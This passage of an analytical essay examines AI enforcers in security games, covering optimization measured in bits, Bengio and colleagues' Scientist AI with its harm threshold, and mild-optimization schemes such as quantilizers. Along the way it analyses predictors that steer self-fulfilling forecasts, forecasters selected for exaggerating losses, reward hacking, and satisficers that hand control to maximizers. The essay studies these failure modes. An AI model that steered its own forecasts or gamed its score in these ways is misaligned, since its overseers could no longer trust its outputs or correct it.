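The essay also claims that agents will be better at prediction itself, because they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to run. For instance, a medical trial that can stop early may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would. The essay adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report what it knows, so it can do whatever a tool can, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

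The inspector's search illustrates the advantage. She needed only ten questions because she chose each one in light of the last answer. A fixed list of evenly spaced policies would have required more than a thousand for the same precision. But her choices affected only what the forecaster computed, and the violator never noticed them. The essay's proof doesn't distinguish such internal choices from actions in the outside world, so it doesn't show that a good forecaster must be able to act on the outside world. It also doesn't establish which system is safer.

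### Proposer, forecaster and chooser

An enforcer that uses conditional forecasts needs a way to propose candidate policies, forecast the violator's response to each, and choose among them. Each step can involve a great deal of optimization.

We can measure the chooser's part in bits. Picking the best of n candidates counts as log₂ n bits, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking the best of 11 policies counts as about 3.5 bits, and the best of 10,000 about 13. The table shows what these bits are worth to the inspector if she compares evenly spaced values of c and the violator breaks any tie against her.

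| Number of policies compared | Bits | Best c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 0 | any | 5.16 on average |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 101 | 6.7 | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| 10,001 | 13.3 | 0.6001 | 1.8003 |

The first 3.5 bits reduce her daily loss by about 3, and the next ten reduce it by only 0.3. The first few bits achieve most of the reduction because a single number, c, describes her policy and good values are common. Any c above 0.6 and up to 0.7 gives a loss of no more than 2.1, and these values make up a tenth of all her policies.

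In a more complicated problem, good policies may be extremely rare. Suppose a policy consisted of 20 numbers, and each had to fall in the right tenth of its range. Only one policy in 10<sup>20</sup> would qualify, which corresponds to about 66 bits. A chooser that compared 10,000 random policies would almost certainly not find one.

A strong proposer can do the optimization that a limited chooser doesn't. The agency with ten patrols and 100 sites can assign its patrols in about 17 trillion ways, so finding the single best assignment takes about 44 bits. If a proposer shortlists 10,000 assignments that include the best, it supplies 31 of those bits and the chooser supplies the other 13. If the shortlist has only two entries and still includes the best, the chooser supplies one bit, but the result is just as optimized. Limiting the chooser's bits therefore achieves little unless the proposer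 is also weak.

Where the candidates come from also affects how likely the enforcer is to encounter a harmful proposal that its score rates highly. Suppose one ordinary proposal in a million scores very well but does serious damage. An enforcer that compares 10,000 ordinary proposals has about a 1 percent chance of encountering one. If designers train the proposer to produce high-scoring proposals, it may learn to produce these harmful ones regularly.

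The forecaster has to solve the violator's problem. In the two-site example this takes one comparison, but a forecaster for a real smuggler must search through routes, boats, bribes and timings to find the most profitable plan against each patrol policy. If the smuggler has 1,000 possible plans, identifying the best one takes about ten bits, and the forecaster repeats this for every policy it considers. All of this optimization is for the smuggler's goals, so a smuggler could use the enforcer's finished table of forecasts to choose a plan.

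Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could use the predictive ability of their own proposed system, Scientist AI, to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about predictors in general. They imagine that a pure predictor would never do something like turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, except that it might output such actions when predicting an agent that would take them. An enforcer's forecaster has to predict agents that want to do harm, so its designers can't avoid this exception by having it predict only harmless agents.

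Bits measure only how selective a step is relative to the candidates it received, not harm or computing effort. An enforcer can optimize only mildly at the chooser's step, where bits are easiest to count, and still depend on a proposer and a forecaster that are powerful optimizers.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for keeping prediction separate from choice. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and little ability to act. They call a system goal-directed if, all else being equal, it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match observed frequencies has no such preference,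 but it acquires one if its designer gives errors on one class twice the weight.

In the plan, every question has a single correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not pick a different answer because of the effects that answer would have. An imperfectly trained one might. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses this possibility with a partly formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers events.

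Their central requirement is that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the consequences of an action, including those of publishing its own forecast, but they may not favor one saved version of the model over another because its forecasts led to better results.

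In the inspector's table, the hardest forecasts to get right are those near c = 0.6, where the violator is almost indifferent. Suppose her agency keeps whichever forecaster is most accurate on the policies she adopts. A forecaster then has an advantage if its table exaggerates the losses near 0.6, because the inspector will move to 0.7, where the violator's choice is easy to predict. Nobody intended to reward this exaggeration, but it makes her lose 2.1 a day instead of about 1.8. Under the rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues, the agency couldn't select forecasters this way, though it could add the new observations to a larger data set and train a new predictor on all of it.

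The predictor's training data would also separate facts from claims. A direct measurement counts as a fact, but most text is included as a record that a particular source said something. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the source made it. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing. The paper lists requirements for converting the data this way but gives no finished method.

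### Who picks among self-fulfilling forecasts?

A disinterested predictor still faces questions with more than one right answer. The 2026 paper gives the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Any probability of a rightward step that the system announces, from one quarter to three quarters, becomes the true probability. All these forecasts are self-consistent, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system announces, and a system free to choose among them could push the marker toward any position.

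Bengio and colleagues require training to treat outcomes alike when the past and the system's starting assumptions give no reason to distinguish them. In the example, a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker toward a position on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward the matching position on the left. Bengio and colleagues point out that the requirement does not rule out steering toward the center, which respects the symmetry because the central position is its own mirror image.

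They assign the remaining choice to a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the predictor and decides what to release. The scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as selecting the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. It is therefore a chooser in the sense used above, and its designers have written down what it optimizes.

### The harm threshold

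The scaffold also checks each answer before releasing it. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system says nothing. It compares the two on a log-odds scale, where

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and withholds the answer if

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α.

The designer sets the threshold α. For any given α, the rule is much stricter about harms that would otherwise be rare. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the difference in log-odds is about 0.70, but if it raises the probability from 50 to 51 percent, the difference is only 0.04. With α = 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second, although each adds one percentage point.

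This test assumes that saying nothing is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Silence is often risky in enforcement. Suppose the harm is an undetected violation at A, and the inspector stays at home unless the system gives her a value of c. Without her, the violator goes to A every day and always escapes. No policy can make that worse, so every policy passes the test, including c = 0, which leaves A unguarded.

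For systems that act, the paper calls for replacing silence with a conservative default action or policy. The inspector could use the worst-case policy, c = 10/13, as its default. The violator would then go to B, so the probability of an undetected violation at A would be zero. Any c below 0.6 would raise that probability sharply, and the scaffold would reject it. Every c above 0.6 would pass, including c = 1. The test would rule out the worst policies, but something else would have to choose among the rest.

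### What the formal argument shows

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the harm check raises the log-odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. The limit is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, for example, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

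Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a large-scale harm occurs only if a check on a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that points toward the dangerous predictors.

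The chatbot figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which the paper says it uses only for illustration and which the theorem doesn't require. A single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. For example, a predictor that consistently underestimated slow psychological harm would approve every one of those replies. The paper's appendix notes a similar possibility, that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalizes.

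According to the paper, neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Proving the theorem takes only a few lines once C is assumed to be finite, so the case for safety depends on the informal reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

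The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistake can cause. In the two-site example, one wrong forecast at c = 0.59 is enough to send the violator to A. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. Safety is relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, so hazards that the data don't reveal are still possible.

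Another limitation is that answers acceptable on their own could together make harm much more likely. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4, so that each stays below a threshold of 0.5. If the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 1 percent to about 36 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a real system would need a further check on its whole course of action, such as a fixed risk budget divided among its answers.

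### When the predictor is part of an agent

The 2026 paper states that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not. The scaffold may search databases, run simulations, or pass on proposals from an untrusted agent for the predictor to check. Bengio and colleagues offer this partly as an answer to the worry that a passive predictor couldn't compete. The whole system can gather information, as Gwern says a capable system must, while the predictor is trained without any reward for results. If a learned component decides which tools to use, they want it judged by how much it improves predictions, with no credit for its effects on the world. They leave the design of full agents, and the safety of agentic scaffolds, to later work.

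An enforcer would be one of these agents. A few lines of scaffold code could send the inspector's ten questions to a Scientist AI and adopt the resulting policy. The predictor would have no preference between A and B, and every answer would be honest, but the scaffold and predictor together would still come within about 0.002 of the smallest possible loss.

Separating the predictor from the chooser doesn't reduce how strongly the system optimizes the policy, but it does put the enforcer's objective in code that people can read and change. If the code scores policies by arrests, a reviewer can find and replace that line, which would be far harder if the predictor's weights encoded the same aim.

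## Can a milder choice rule keep the benefit of strong forecasts?

Designers can program the enforcer to choose a policy that falls short of the best one. They hope to keep most of the benefit of the forecasts while lowering the chance that the enforcer chooses an extreme policy with a flaw nobody noticed. They could give the enforcer a fixed menu, let it accept any policy above a threshold, cap how far it may depart from current practice, or have it draw at random from the better policies. In the two-site example, small changes in the settings of these restraints can make a large difference to the loss. The random draw also has a deeper problem, because a violator that knows the choice rule responds to the rule, which makes choosing a rule another way of choosing c.

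To compare the restraints, suppose the inspector considers 11 policies, and that at c = 0.6 the violator breaks the tie against her.

| Policy | Violator goes to | Inspector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | A | 10 |
| c = 0.1 | A | 9 |
| c = 0.2 | A | 8 |
| c = 0.3 | A | 7 |
| c = 0.4 | A | 6 |
| c = 0.5 | A | 5 |
| c = 0.6 | A | 4 |
| c = 0.7 | B | 2.1 |
| c = 0.8 | B | 2.4 |
| c = 0.9 | B | 2.7 |
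| c = 1 | B | 3 |

The best policy on this list is 0.7, with a loss of 2.1. An inspector without forecasts could pick 0.8 and lose at most 2.4 wherever the violator goes. If a restraint leaves an inspector who uses forecasts with a loss above 2.4, she would have done better to ignore them.

### A fixed menu

With a fixed menu, the enforcer picks the best policy from a list that someone else has drawn up. Security agencies have a practical reason to want short lists. In *The Price of Usability*, McCarthy, Laan and colleagues (2018) explain that the best policy in a security game typically randomizes over many patrol plans, and staff would have to know the procedures for all of them. McCarthy and colleagues propose a way to compute policies that are easier to carry out, and report that the resulting loss of quality is typically not high.

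That helps the agencies, but it also means a short menu does little to make an enforcer mild. A strong proposer can put the best policy on even a two-entry menu, and in an easy problem a random menu can include a good enough policy. About 79 percent of the possible three-policy menus from the table include at least one value above 0.6, so the inspector would usually lose no more than 3.

The main advantage of a menu is that people can examine every policy on it before the enforcer chooses. A committee can check three policies for harms that the score leaves out, but not 17 trillion. The committee still needs forecasts to find these harms. For example, a policy of c = 0.7 sends every violation to B, though it looks like a modest change from an even split.

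### A threshold

A satisficing enforcer accepts any policy with a good enough expected result. If the inspector accepts any loss of at most 3, the values from 0.7 to 1.0 all pass, and the threshold alone doesn't determine which she adopts. If she checks values from 0 upward, she stops at 0.7, the best policy on the list. If she checks from 1 downward, she stops immediately and loses 3. If she picks one of the four at random, she loses 2.55 on average, which is more than the 2.4 she could have guaranteed without forecasts.

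A stricter threshold would help, but the inspector has to know what is achievable to set one. No policy on the list passes a threshold of 2, and only c = 0.7 passes a threshold of 2.1, so using 2.1 is the same as optimizing fully. Finding a threshold that is demanding but still leaves a choice requires solving most of the original problem.

The wiki entry *Mild optimization*, which also uses the example of an AI told to paint one car pink, covers the standard objections to satisficing. One concerns a naive version in which the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing from painting a second car for its own sake. Capping the score this way doesn't limit the AI's effort, because an AI that maximizes its expected score still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance and might use enormous resources to get it.

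A threshold on the expected score avoids this, because an AI that needs only a 0.95 chance of success can stop once it reaches that chance. But the threshold also permits any plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme the plan is. Bengio and colleagues' harm threshold has the same limitation, since it rejects some answers without ranking the rest.

The remaining objection is that a satisficer may create a maximizer. An inspector who needs a loss of at most 3 could use software that searches for the smallest possible loss, and its answer would meet the requirement. According to *Mild optimization*, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficing AI can approve of its own choice rule but can equally approve of replacing itself with a maximizer. Maximizing can also enter a large system at many points without such a replacement, since taking the highest-ranking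 option is often as easy to program as taking a random good one.

### A cap on departure from the status quo

A cap limits how far the enforcer may move from its current policy. Suppose the inspector currently splits her time evenly. If she may change c by at most 0.1, the best she can do is 0.6, where the violator still goes to A and she loses 4. This gives her about a third of the available improvement. If she may change c by 0.2, she moves to 0.7 and gets all of it, with a loss of 2.1. She can't tell in advance how much of the improvement a cap allows unless she knows the value of c at which the violator switches.

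The starting point matters just as much. From c = 0.1, a cap of 0.2 leaves her at 0.3 with a loss of 7. If the cap allows her to move 0.1 each month, measured from her current policy, she can go from 0.5 to 0.7 in two months. A cap limits her in the long run only if her agency measures it from a fixed reference policy.

AI researchers use similar restraints against reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes limiting how far a system can drift from a trusted reference as a central defense, because scores become unreliable in situations the reference rarely covers. It also warns that optimizing less strongly does not fix an unreliable score.

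Some methods penalize departures from the baseline instead of setting a hard limit on them. Laidlaw and colleagues' method penalizes a system according to how far the situations it visits and the actions it takes there differ from those of a baseline policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links this approach to worst-case reasoning by showing that its own robust training objective is equivalent to a form of regularized optimization, or optimization with such a penalty.

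A penalty doesn't guarantee gradual change when the violator responds sharply. Suppose the inspector adds λ to her loss for each unit that c moves from 0.5. Her total loss is then 5 if she stays at 0.5, 4 + 0.1λ if she moves to 0.6, and 2.1 + 0.2λ if she moves to 0.7. She moves to 0.7 if λ is below 14.5 and stays at 0.5 if λ is higher, so no penalty makes her choose 0.6.

An enforcer under a cap or a penalty still looks for the best policy it can find. In *Designing the Game to Play*, Shi, Tang and colleagues study a defender who can change the attacker's payoffs as well as allocate patrols. A budget limits the total change to the payoffs, and the defender optimizes fully within it.

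### A random draw from the best policies

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a choice rule that limits how strongly an AI selects for a high score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws from that part at random. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top 10 percent. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

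Taylor proved that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the base distribution. "Cost" here means any harm that the score leaves out. The proof depends on one fact, which Carey (2019) isolates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

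Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The quantilizer drops the actions below the cutoff. It scales up the probabilities of the others by 1/q, except that an action at the cutoff may get less. If we multiply both sides by the action's cost, which can't be negative, and add up over all actions, we get

Σ<sub>a</sub> Q(a) cost(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ<sub>a</sub> γ(a) cost(a).

Suppose the inspector's base distribution gives each of the 11 policies a probability of 1/11. If she draws from the best four, q is 4/11, and each of the four is 2.75 times as likely as before. Now suppose one policy has a hidden cost of 11, and she doesn't know which. The expected hidden cost under the base distribution is 1. A maximizer always picks 0.7, so it incurs a cost of 11 if that policy is the flawed one. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 2.75, whichever policy is flawed.

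She can also use this to choose q. Suppose for now that the violator sees the value she has drawn, so that each policy has the fixed loss in the table, and that the hidden cost averages 1 under the base distribution. Her guaranteed total is the average loss of the policies she draws from, plus 1/q. This total is 13.1 if she always takes the best policy, 5.30 if she draws from the best four, 5.03 for the best six, 5.40 for the best eight and 6.02 for the best ten, so drawing from the best six gives the lowest guaranteed total. If the hidden cost averaged 0.1 instead, she should draw from the best three.

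According to the post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Taylor also showed that quantilizing gives the highest expected score for any limit on how much more likely an action may become than in the base distribution. A rule that always picks a single action, such as one that maximizes a weighted mixture of the score and similarity to human behavior, has no such protection, because that action may carry all the hidden harm.

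A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. So even if it rarely builds a maximizer, it may not reliably build another quantilizer.

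### Limits of the quantilizer guarantee

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If harmful plans are common among those that score well, a random draw will often pick one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers among other decision rules, so randomness alone doesn't remove the worry that an AI will try to gain power.

Taylor's guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If the inspector draws from the top half of her options on each of ten days, a particular ten-day sequence can be up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. A plan that is harmful only as a whole, and that no human would carry out from start to finish, can therefore become much more likely. The inspector could avoid this by drawing once from complete ten-day plans, but she would have far more options to rank. MIRI acknowledges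 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey worked out how the best choice rule depends on the kind of mistake in the score. If the true result can be much worse than the score but not much better, and the base distribution is reasonably good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the true result can be much better than the score but only slightly worse, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If the mistake can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating gives any guarantee.

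Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the AI's score differed from the true measure of success. In one, a car had to escape from a valley but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded human runs per task. On all three tasks, they beat the system trained to maximize the flawed score. Only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would work.

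*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similarly modest benefit from a related rule for models that control robots. The system generated 75 candidates, scored them, and drew one at random, favoring higher scores. Without selection, 43.8 percent of runs ended in safe completion. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 points, but most of the gain disappeared when the draw depended only weakly on the scores. No setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

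Neither set of experiments included an opponent who knew the choice rule. Taylor's guarantee does allow for a limited adversary. *Mild optimization* describes quantilizing as maximizing against an adversary that can make some outcomes very bad, as long as the expected result of ordinary behavior stays within a fixed limit. A smuggler has no such limit, and he can wait to see what the enforcer does before deciding where to cause harm.

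### When the violator knows the choice rule

Suppose the inspector draws a new value of c each morning from the best k policies in the table, then uses that value to decide at random which site to visit. The violator knows the rule but not the draw, so it goes to the site that is more profitable on average over all the values she might have drawn. If it can see the draw, it responds to that value instead.

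| She draws from the best | Values of c | Average c | Loss if the violator knows only the rule | Loss if it sees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 policies | 0.7 to 1 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 6 policies | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| 8 policies | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 4.03 |
| 10 policies | 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.92 |

If the violator sees the draw, drawing from more policies increases the inspector's loss, as one would expect. If the violator knows only the rule, her loss falls as she goes from four policies to eight, where it is lower than the 2.1 she would get by always picking the best policy on the list. Her loss then more than doubles from eight policies to ten.

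The average column explains this odd pattern. For a violator that can't see the draw, "draw from the best eight" is equivalent to c = 0.65, which is closer to the ideal of just over 0.6 than any value in the original list. With ten policies, the average falls below 0.6 and the violator moves to A. The inspector could use the same effect deliberately. If her menu contains only 0.5 and 0.7, she can choose 0.7 on 55 percent of days and 0.5 on the rest, which gives an average coverage of 0.61 and a loss of 1.83. An enforcer that may randomize over a menu can therefore adopt policies that its supervisors never put on the menu.

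*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) notes that the follower in a Stackelberg game responds to the leader's mixed strategy. A choice rule that draws a policy at random specifies a mixed strategy, so a violator that knows the rule treats the rule itself as the enforcer's policy.

The enforcer's forecasts therefore have to be conditional on the rule. The inspector chose her best eight values from forecasts of what the violator would do if it knew c. For c = 0.3, she forecast that the violator would go to A and she would lose 7. But under this rule the violator expects 0.65 and goes to B, so when she draws 0.3, she catches it 70 percent of the time and loses only 0.9. Her ranking is also no longer valid, because 0.3 is the best of the eight values and 1 is the worst as long as the violator goes to B. However, she can't favor the low values without lowering the average and sending the violator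 back to A.

Taylor's guarantee has a similar problem, because its proof assumes that each action does the same harm under the base distribution as under the quantilizer. Suppose each undetected violation at B pollutes a well, doing 10 units of harm that the inspector's score omits. Under the base distribution, c averages 0.5, so the violator always goes to A and the well stays clean. The expected hidden harm is then zero, so the guarantee appears to imply that a quantilizer will do no hidden harm for any q. But if the inspector draws from the best four policies, the violator goes to B and escapes detection there 85 percent of the time, which does 8.5 units of hidden harm a day on average.

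If the violator sees the draw, each value of c leads to a fixed amount of hidden harm, and the guarantee holds. The expected hidden harm in that case is about 3.09 under the base distribution and 8.5 under the quantilizer, exactly 2.75 times as much. The guarantee fails when the violator doesn't see the draw, because it then responds to the rule as a whole, so changing q changes the harm from every action.

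This failure is inferred from the two-site example and is not an established result, but the comments on *When to use quantilization* raise a similar concern. A reader suggested using quantilizer-like cutoffs for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores, so that good teachers would be confident of passing and have no reason to teach to the test. Another commenter replied that if the teachers are agents, there is not yet any game-theoretic argument that the gap between measured and true performance will stay bounded, because they might all exploit the measure as much as they can.

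An enforcer can restore the guarantee by assigning each policy the largest hidden cost that any response by the violator could produce. That cost no longer depends on what the violator does, so the proof works again. In the well example, the largest hidden cost of a policy is 10c, which averages 5 under the base distribution. The limit for a draw from the best four is 13.75, which is useless because the harm can never exceed 10. For a draw from the best eight, it is about 6.9, close to the actual 6.5. The repaired guarantee is useful mainly when q is large, and the enforcer has to consider every response that might do hidden harm, including ones it thinks are unlikely.

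Field trials may not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* observes that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. If violators behave as usual during a trial, the cost of each action may look fixed until the agency adopts the rule permanently.

### Who sets q?

A designer who chooses how many policies the inspector draws from also chooses the average c. For a violator that knows only the rule, the average c is 0.7 if the inspector draws from the best seven policies, 0.65 for the best eight and 0.6 for the best nine. Eight gives the smallest forecast loss, so a designer who picks it for that reason has solved a version of the Stackelberg problem, even though the AI only makes random draws.

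*Games and Meta-Games* (2015), which concerns pricing rules for auctions of several items, treats the design process as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first by choosing a mechanism and the participants respond. By analogy, a quantilizer's designer is the leader in a game with the violator. Letting the AI adjust q for itself would give this role back to the AI. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat the threshold of their quantilizing agent as a parameter supplied from outside, and leave open when an agent could adapt it from experience.

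A small change in q can also cause a sudden failure. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows until something breaks. That warning concerns making q too small, so that the system optimizes too hard. Against a violator that knows only the rule, the inspector can instead make q too large. Her loss falls steadily as q rises from 4/11 to 8/11, then jumps from 1.95 to 4 at 9/11, where the average reaches 0.6 and the violator breaks the tie against her. An agency tuning q by trial and error would have good reason to try 9/11, because the previous increases had all reduced its loss.

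The best reply to this argument is that the amount of optimization matters, not just whether there is any. Choosing once among four values of q takes two bits of optimization. For the agency with ten patrols and 100 sites, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 adds about ten more, making 12, while finding the single best assignment takes about 44. In the two-site example, two bits are enough to get within 0.15 of the smallest possible loss, but only because the problem is simple. In the larger problem, an AI that searched every assignment would be far more likely than the quantilizer to find a rare plan that scores well because of a flaw in the score.

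People can also supervise a choice among four rules much more closely. They need only four forecasts and can ask outside experts to challenge each one. They can consider who would be harmed if violations moved from A to B. They can publish the rule, which removes the uncertainty about whether violators know it. None of this is practical when an AI compares trillions of policies.

The reply depends on the designer choosing only once. After bad months, there will be pressure to change q, the base distribution, or the score. Each revision selects again for low loss, and over several years many small revisions could amount to a thorough search. The base distribution also can't come from a strong optimizer, because a plan drawn at random from a thousand carefully optimized patrol plans is still strongly optimized.

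The wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. For an enforcer, its most useful feature may be that the designer can fix in advance a number for how strongly the AI selects. To choose that number, the designer must still predict how violators will respond to the rule. In the two-site example, a mistake of one step, from eight policies to nine, more than doubles the loss.

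## What happens when the conditional forecasts are wrong?

A wrong forecast can leave the enforcer worse off than no forecast, and the direction of the error matters more than its size. In the two-site example, the violator switches from A to B at c = 0.6. If the inspector estimates the switch at 0.58, she sets c to 0.58 and expects to lose 1.74 a day, but the violator still goes to A and she loses 4.2. If she estimates it at 0.62, she loses 1.86, only 0.06 more than the minimum. To underestimate the switch point, she only has to believe that an undetected violation at A is worth 3.5 to the violator when it is worth 4.

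The inspector can protect herself against forecast errors by inspecting A somewhat more often than is optimal under her forecast. At c = 0.65 she loses 1.95 a day, and the violator still goes to B even if an undetected violation at A is worth as much as 5.4 to it. This margin adds 0.15 to her daily loss, but she keeps about 70 percent of the improvement that perfect forecasts would give her over the worst-case policy, under which she loses 2.31.

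The best margin depends on how uncertain she is. If she knows only that an undetected violation at A is worth between 3 and 5 to the violator, the best margin is about 0.036. If her errors in estimating the switch instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best margin is about 0.044, and she expects to lose about 1.95.

Whether forecasts this uncertain are worth using depends on how likely a violation at A is. Under the self-consistent forecast, that probability is 3/13 (about 23 percent), and every policy has the same expected loss of 2.31. Any c below 10/13 does better than the worst-case policy if the actual probability is lower than 3/13, and worse if it is higher.

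### When a more accurate prediction leads to a worse result

Reducing the average forecast error, as forecasters usually try to do, doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, study an enforcer who must predict something violators already know. In their example, a ranger predicts where elephants will be and plans patrols for that prediction. Poachers see both the patrol probabilities and the elephants' true locations, and choose the best place to strike. The ranger's prediction matters only through the patrol plan and doesn't move the elephants, so this is not performative prediction.

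One of their proofs uses a park with nine cells and one guard. If poachers go to a cell worth s that the guard covers with probability a, the ranger's expected payoff is s(2a − 1). The middle cell is actually worth 3, six others are worth 1 and two are worth nothing. If the ranger knew these values, she could hold her expected loss to about 0.79. Suppose she instead predicts that every cell is worth 1, so her errors add up to 4. She spreads the guard evenly, the poachers go to the middle cell, and her expected loss is 2.33. If she predicts that the middle cell is worth 9 and the rest are worth nothing, her errors add up to 12. But she then guards the middle more than half the time, the poachers go to a cell worth 1, and she loses at most 1. The second prediction is worse by every standard measure of accuracy, but it leads to a smaller loss because it identifies the cell where an unguarded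 attack would hurt most.

Handina and colleagues also prove that a false prediction sometimes serves a player better than a true one. In the game they use to prove this, the players reach a Nash equilibrium, and a player who knows the true state gets 0.5. If the player wrongly believes that low actions are ruinous, it chooses a higher action, the opponent adjusts, and the player gets about 0.62. The false belief substitutes for commitment, though a player who knew the truth and could commit would get more, about 0.72. An enforcer who already adopts the Stackelberg policy can't gain from a false belief, because no other policy would give her a higher payoff given how the violator actually responds.

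Another of their theorems concerns how many policies lie close to a switching boundary, where a small change alters the violator's best response. Suppose the enforcer and the violator each have N actions, and call a policy "near" a boundary if it is within a distance k/N of one, where k is at most one half. Under some conditions on the shape of the regions, the share of policies near a boundary is at least

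1 − (1 − k√2/N)<sup>N−1</sup>.

With k = 0.5, the formula gives 35 percent for two actions and 48 percent for ten. The result approaches 51 percent as N grows, even though the distance that counts as near keeps shrinking. The conditions hold in the two-site example with k = 0.4, where the formula gives 28 percent, exactly the share of values of c within 0.14 of the switch.

The theorem applies to policies drawn at random and doesn't measure how much the enforcer loses by crossing a boundary. An enforcer who optimizes is at greater risk than one who picks a policy at random, because the best policy is often on a boundary. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove that if the best policy in a standard security game covers no site with certainty, the violator is indifferent among all the sites that get any coverage. Such a policy is therefore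 at a point where many boundaries meet.

Handina and colleagues tested four ways of training a predictor on two simulated security games. One used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia, and the other used passenger numbers from 123 Manhattan subway stations. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| How the predictor was trained | Wildlife: prediction error | Wildlife: payoff | Subway: prediction error | Subway: payoff |
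|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.110 | −0.831 | 0.409 | −13.611 |
| For accuracy, keeping the version with the best payoff | 0.118 | −0.785 | 0.559 | −13.160 |
| For the defender's payoff, with a weight on accuracy | 0.433 | −0.404 | 1.104 | −12.829 |
| Alternating between accuracy and payoff | 0.458 | −0.173 | 0.736 | −12.578 |

The alternating method cut the defender's loss by 79 percent in the wildlife game and by 8 percent in the subway game, although its predictions were much less accurate. No method was best in every case, and the third method's payoff varied widely between runs of the wildlife game. The data on elephants and passengers were real, but the attackers were simulated, with known payoffs and perfect information. The experiments therefore measure how much the defender loses by mispredicting what is at stake in each place, but not by mispredicting poachers.

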